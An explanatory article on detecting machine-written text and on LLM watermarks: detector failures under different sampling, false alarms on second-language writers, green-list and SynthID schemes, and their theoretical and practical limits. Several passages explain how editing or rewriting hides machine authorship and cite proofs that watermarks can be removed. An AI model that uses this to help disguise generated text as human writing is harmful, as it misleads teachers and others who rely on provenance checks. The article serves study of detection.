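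In practice, a detector rarely has access to the sampling settings used to generate a text, and a change in those settings can make its labels wrong. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, generated text from one small Llama model under 37 sampling configurations. The AUROC of an existing detector ranged from about 0.99 to about 0.01. An AUROC near zero means that the detector separates human and machine text almost perfectly but reverses the labels. This detector relies on the assumption that machine text is less surprising than human text, and some configurations made it more surprising. A classifier that the researchers trained on a mixture of all the configurations was at least 95% accurate on each, so the low scores came from the detector's assumption and not from similarity between human and machine text.

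### Many human writers

The same classifier's accuracy also depended on which human texts it was tested on. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the human texts in the test with news articles from another source, average accuracy fell to 72%, even though the training data included news. The theorem assumes a single distribution of human text, P, but writing varies from person to person, and the same person writes differently for different purposes.

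Garland applies this to a university that has one essay from a student and does not know how that student usually writes. If a share π of students write within a total variation distance δ of machine text, a detector that catches a share β of machine text must have an average false alarm rate of at least π(β − δ). For example, if 10% of students are within 0.05 of machine text, a detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays wrongly flags at least 7.5% of human-written ones. If no individual student may face a false alarm rate above 1%, and the student closest to machine text is 0.05 away, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine text. Better engineering cannot get around these limits, but comparing an essay with the student's earlier work could.

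Garland chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. But given a detector's results, the inequality limits how common such writers can be in a sample. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of machine text with one false alarm in 9,687 human texts. Even allowing for chance, writers within 0.05 of the machine text must have written fewer than one in a thousand of those human texts. The share could be higher in a class with many second-language writers or on an assignment with a rigid format.

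*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) compares contrasting results from research on second-language writers. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. The essays that all seven flagged had unusually predictable wording, which several early detectors treated as a sign of machine writing. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though a machine had now helped write them.

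Jiang and colleagues instead built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admissions test. They reported that the detectors separated these essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of bias against non-native writers. As Schnell explains, the two results are compatible because Liang's team tested general-purpose products, while Jiang's team trained and tested on the same kind of essay. The 61.3% therefore shows that those products were unsafe for such students in 2023, but not that second-language writing and machine text overlap too much for any detector to separate them.

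### Edited text

Many texts are written partly by a person and partly by a machine, and these are harder to classify. In the 860-document sample of Desai and colleagues, the best language models correctly classified 96–99% of fully machine-written texts as machine prose, but only 77–81% of texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, rewritten or polished. Some of these errors are debatable, since the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2% of the words.

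Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, study the opposite case, in which someone edits machine text, and calculate how much editing would make it completely undetectable. In their model, each token comes from the language model with probability 1 − ε and from an editor with probability ε. The editor can choose words in any way, including in response to the text so far.

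The editor can add words that the model uses too rarely, but some of the model's own choices always remain. Every word keeps at least 1 − ε times the probability that the model gave it. To match a human writer exactly, the editor therefore needs the model's probability for a word, divided by the writer's, never to exceed 1/(1 − ε). Li and colleagues define D₀ as the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio over all words and contexts, for whichever human writer makes it smallest. The smallest share of replacements that can hide the machine is then

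ε = 1 − exp(−D₀)

In the toy language, the crude model uses "no" twice as often as human writers, so D₀ is ln 2 and the threshold is 50%. An editor who replaces a random half of the words with "yes" raises the share of "yes" from 1/2 to 3/4, which is the human share. The closer model uses "no" only 4/3 times as often, so replacing 25% of its words is enough. If D₀ is 0.22, a word is at most about 25% more likely under the model than in the closest writer's text, and the threshold is about 20%.

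At or above the threshold, the editor can make every detector useless, however long the text is. Li and colleagues prove that, below the threshold, a test exists whose false alarm and miss probabilities both shrink towards zero as the text gets longer, whatever the editor does. The proof assumes that each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones and that, in any context, people and the model can use the same words. The test also requires knowledge of the range of human writers and the share of edits, which nobody has in practice.

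The 20% figure assumes an ideal editor who knows both distributions and uses them to choose replacements. Someone who rewrites every fifth word by instinct would usually leave more evidence. A single overused word can also raise the threshold greatly. If words were independent and every person used "tapestry" at the average human rate, GPT-4o's 155-fold overuse would put the threshold above 99%. But the threshold applies to texts of unlimited length. A short text may not contain the word at all, so much lighter editing could be enough to hide that a model wrote it.

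Existing detectors can fail well before the threshold because of how they add up evidence. Many average a score over all the tokens, so a few very surprising words from an editor can outweigh the rest. Li and colleagues limited how much any one token could count, and tested this on machine text in which they had replaced 20% with human passages at random places. At a 5% false alarm rate, the limit raised the detection rate of Binoculars, a widely used detector that compares two language models' predictions, by 27 percentage points.

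## Can a watermark make text detectable again?

An ordinary detector has only the text, so it relies on unintended differences between human and machine writing. A watermark is a signal that the developer deliberately adds while the model writes. A watermark detector also has a secret key, and it tests whether the text depends on that key.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the two words are equally likely. An ordinary program picks one at random, while a watermarking program calculates its pick from the key and the preceding words. The picks still look random to anyone without the key, but someone with it can recompute each pick and compare it with the text. A person writing without the key has a 1/2 chance of matching each pick, so about one human text in a million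 would match 20 out of 20 by chance.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, treat watermark detection as a test of independence. The "human" hypothesis is that the text is independent of the random numbers the key generates, and the "machine" hypothesis is that it depends on them. The detector no longer needs the human distribution, P. Whatever a person writes, the chance of a false alarm depends only on the randomness of the key, so it can be as low for a second-language writer as for a novelist.

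### Favouring a secret list of words

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) proposed favouring some words over others. Before each token, the program uses the key and the preceding tokens to select a random part of the vocabulary, often half, as the "green list". It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e^δ.

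At δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise about 7.4-fold. A combined 50% chance of a green token becomes 88%. But when the model gives a 99% probability to a word outside the green list, the chance of a green token rises only from 1% to 7%, so the model still usually writes that word.

To check a text, the detector rebuilds the list at each position and counts the green tokens, without running the language model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the score as

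z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the list. If half the vocabulary is green and 130 of 200 tokens are, z = (130 − 100)/√50 = 4.2. Chance alone would produce a count that high in about one human text in 75,000. With 65 green tokens out of 100, the share is the same, but z is only 3 and the figure is one in 570.

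These probabilities assume that each token is a separate piece of evidence. Real text repeats phrases, and a repeated phrase produces the same lists again. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) therefore counted each repeated run of tokens only once. They also tried 50 keys for each method, kept the one whose false alarms best matched the theory, and checked the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

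Words on the green list appear more often than they would without the watermark. A larger δ makes shorter texts detectable but damages the writing more. At δ = 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z above 5 with as few as 35 tokens when the program compared several candidate continuations as it wrote.

### Marking text without changing the average output

SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind, avoids this distortion by changing only how the program makes its random choices. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tournament between words.

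In the simplest version, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. The key and the four preceding tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The program keeps the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random. Averaged over all possible keys, each candidate is equally likely to be kept, so the chosen token follows the model's own distribution, Q. With any one key, however, the chosen tokens tend to have high scores.

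For two equally likely words, the winner has a score of 1 with probability 5/8, compared with 1/2 in human text. In general, the probability is

1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

where p is the model's probability for each word. If the model is certain of the next word, Σp² is 1 and the watermark has no effect. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, only "Mathematica" will do.

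Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, each with its own set of scores. The winners of one round meet in the next, and the detector averages the scores over all tokens and rounds. Each round leaves less variety among the remaining candidates, so later rounds add less evidence. A version with more than two candidates per match gives a stronger mark but distorts the output. In a live test on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, user ratings showed no significant difference between marked and unmarked text.

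A watermark can be noticeable even if it leaves the model's output unchanged on average. With a fixed key, the same four preceding tokens always produce the same scores, so an outsider who samples repeatedly from the same context might notice that certain words appear unusually often. SynthID-Text can limit this effect within a response by switching the watermark off when a context repeats.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, looked for such preferences in Claude, which uses a version of SynthID-Text. The test had the model copy a number and then choose one of four fruits, to see whether the number affected the choice. It found no watermark in ten initial configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says it watermarks. Experiments on a small open model suggested one possible reason. If the watermarking program counts the prompt as earlier text, it treats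 the copied number as a repeat and turns the watermark off for the fruit choice.

In a redesigned test, Fable's choices varied strongly with the number, while the choices of two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked barely varied. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed an effect as large as Fable's. After Anthropic marked the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar pattern without refusing any requests, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation.

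A stronger guarantee is possible in theory. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, constructed a watermark that no efficient program can detect without the key, however many prompts it tries. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Their program begins each response without a watermark and tracks its empirical entropy, the surprise of the text so far, measured in bits (base-2 logarithms) instead of nats. A passage with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Once the total is high enough, the program combines that opening text with the key to generate random numbers for the rest of the response. Such an unlikely opening almost never occurs twice, so the numbers are almost always new and an outsider has no repeated context to study.

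Detection works only if the text contains enough empirical entropy. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) requires an amount that grows with the square root of the text's length, because the score of an unmarked text varies by chance and that variation grows at the same rate. If every token contributes the same entropy, halving the entropy per token quadruples the length needed. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, the only way to mark the answer is to change it, and anyone who knows the original answer will notice.

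*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) notes that this construction lacked experimental validation and might generate text too slowly for practical use. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) showed how to build watermarks that are undetectable without the key and survive some changes to the text.

### Unpredictability instead of a gap

Detection without a watermark requires a difference between P and Q. A model that imitated people perfectly would remove that difference, but its text could still be watermarked, because a watermark needs only varied text and the model's writing would be as varied as human language.

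He and colleagues proved how much variety is enough. If the watermark leaves the average output unchanged, the lowest miss rate that any scheme can achieve is

Σ max(Q(x) − α, 0)

where α is the highest false alarm rate allowed for any human text, and the sum runs over every text x that the model might produce.

To see why, consider a single text x. A person could have written it, so at most a share α of the possible keys may flag it. The probability that the model produces x under a key that flags it is therefore at most α. If the model's total probability of producing x, Q(x), is larger than α, it must produce x undetected with probability at least Q(x) − α.

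If a model gives one particular reply 90% of the time and the detector is allowed to flag 1% of human texts by mistake, at least 89% of the model's output escapes detection, whatever the watermark. This minimum falls to zero if the text is long and varied enough that no single version has a probability above 1%. Letting the watermark distort the output lowers the minimum only by the amount of distortion allowed, so a total variation distance of 0.1 from the original output lowers it from 89% to 79%.

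The table shows how differently the two kinds of detection behave in the toy language of "yes" and "no". The unaided figures are the text lengths at which the 2020 formula gives a 1% miss rate. The watermark figures are the lengths at which an ideal scheme could have no misses with a 1% false alarm rate, which becomes possible once even the most likely text has a probability below 1%.

| Model | Probability of "yes" | Words needed without a watermark | Words needed with an ideal watermark |
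|---|---|---|---|
| Crude model | 1/2 | 35 | 7 |
| Closer model | 2/3 | 281 | 12 |
| Perfect imitator | 3/4 | No length is enough | 17 |
| Closer model after training on ratings | 95% | 21 | 90 |

The perfect imitator's text is impossible to detect without a watermark, but with an ideal one, 17 words are enough. Training on ratings made the closer model easier to detect without a watermark, but it also left the model so few real choices that detecting a watermark takes far more text.

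Practical schemes fall well short of these figures because He and colleagues' ideal scheme plans the whole text at once, while real programs choose one token at a time. With a single-round tournament and fresh scores for each word, a detector would need about 600 words from the perfect imitator to keep both error rates to 1%.

Identifying which of N users generated a text takes more tokens than detecting the watermark. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* that, for watermarks that leave the average output unchanged, the number of tokens needed to identify the user grows as ln N divided by the entropy per token.

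Real models may be moving toward the table's last row. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human ratings can narrow their choices further. This certainty weakened the watermarks when Fernandez and colleagues had models of different sizes rewrite and watermark passages from Dickens. Larger models preserved the meaning better, but only small ones could produce strong marks. Even the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models had too little entropy for a strong mark, so size was not the only factor.

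The trade-off was sharper for computer code. Fernandez and colleagues had four Llama models rewrite short programs, with word choice set to be more random than usual. The table shows how many rewritten programs still passed their tests, and how many of those the detector identified as watermarked at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Model size (parameters) | Programs that passed | Watermark found in passing programs |
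|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 53% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 71% | 29% |
| 70 billion | 90% | 0% |

Rewriting is a hard case for watermarks because the original text already fixes most of the content, and a rewritten program must also still work. A model writing a new essay has many more choices, so these results do not mean that large models cannot watermark ordinary prose.

### Limits in practice

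A watermark works only if the company that runs the model adds it. As of December 2026, Google marks most of its generated text with SynthID, according to Information Age, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks. The EU's AI Act has required machine-readable marks on generated text from new systems since 2 August and from older ones since 2 December. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the fines at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

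Each provider has its own key, so a teacher who wanted to check an essay would need access to every provider's detector. False alarms would also add up. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human essays, together they would flag almost 10%. Providers can avoid this by setting much stricter thresholds, but the detectors then need longer texts to identify a watermark.

A watermark is also weaker evidence of authorship than it might seem. A translation by Claude carries a full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. An essay that Claude only proofread may contain too few of Claude's word choices for a watermark to be detected.

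Models with openly released weights are harder to watermark, because green lists and tournaments are part of the program that picks the words, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer controls that program. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues proposed putting the watermark in the weights instead. They add a small random amount to the model's built-in preference for each token, which makes some tokens slightly more common and others slightly rarer. The detector adds up these amounts for the distinct tokens in a text, and about 300 tokens are enough for reliable detection.

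Christ and colleagues prove that removing this mark must damage the model's writing if the attacker is uncertain enough about the original weights. When the mark is detected from text, the proof covers only attackers who change those built-in preferences. In experiments on two older models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, the strongest attack they tested cut the detection rate to 50% only after the text's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100. The scheme does not stop anyone from using an open model that never had a watermark.

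Editing weakens every kind of watermark. In the earlier example, 130 of 200 tokens were green. If a person rewrites half of that text, only about 115 green tokens remain: 65 in the original half and 50 expected by chance in the new half. The z-score falls from 4.2 to 2.1, which about one human text in 50 reaches by chance. Longer texts can withstand more editing because the remaining evidence still adds up. However, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that a sufficiently strong attacker can remove any watermark from a language model's output.
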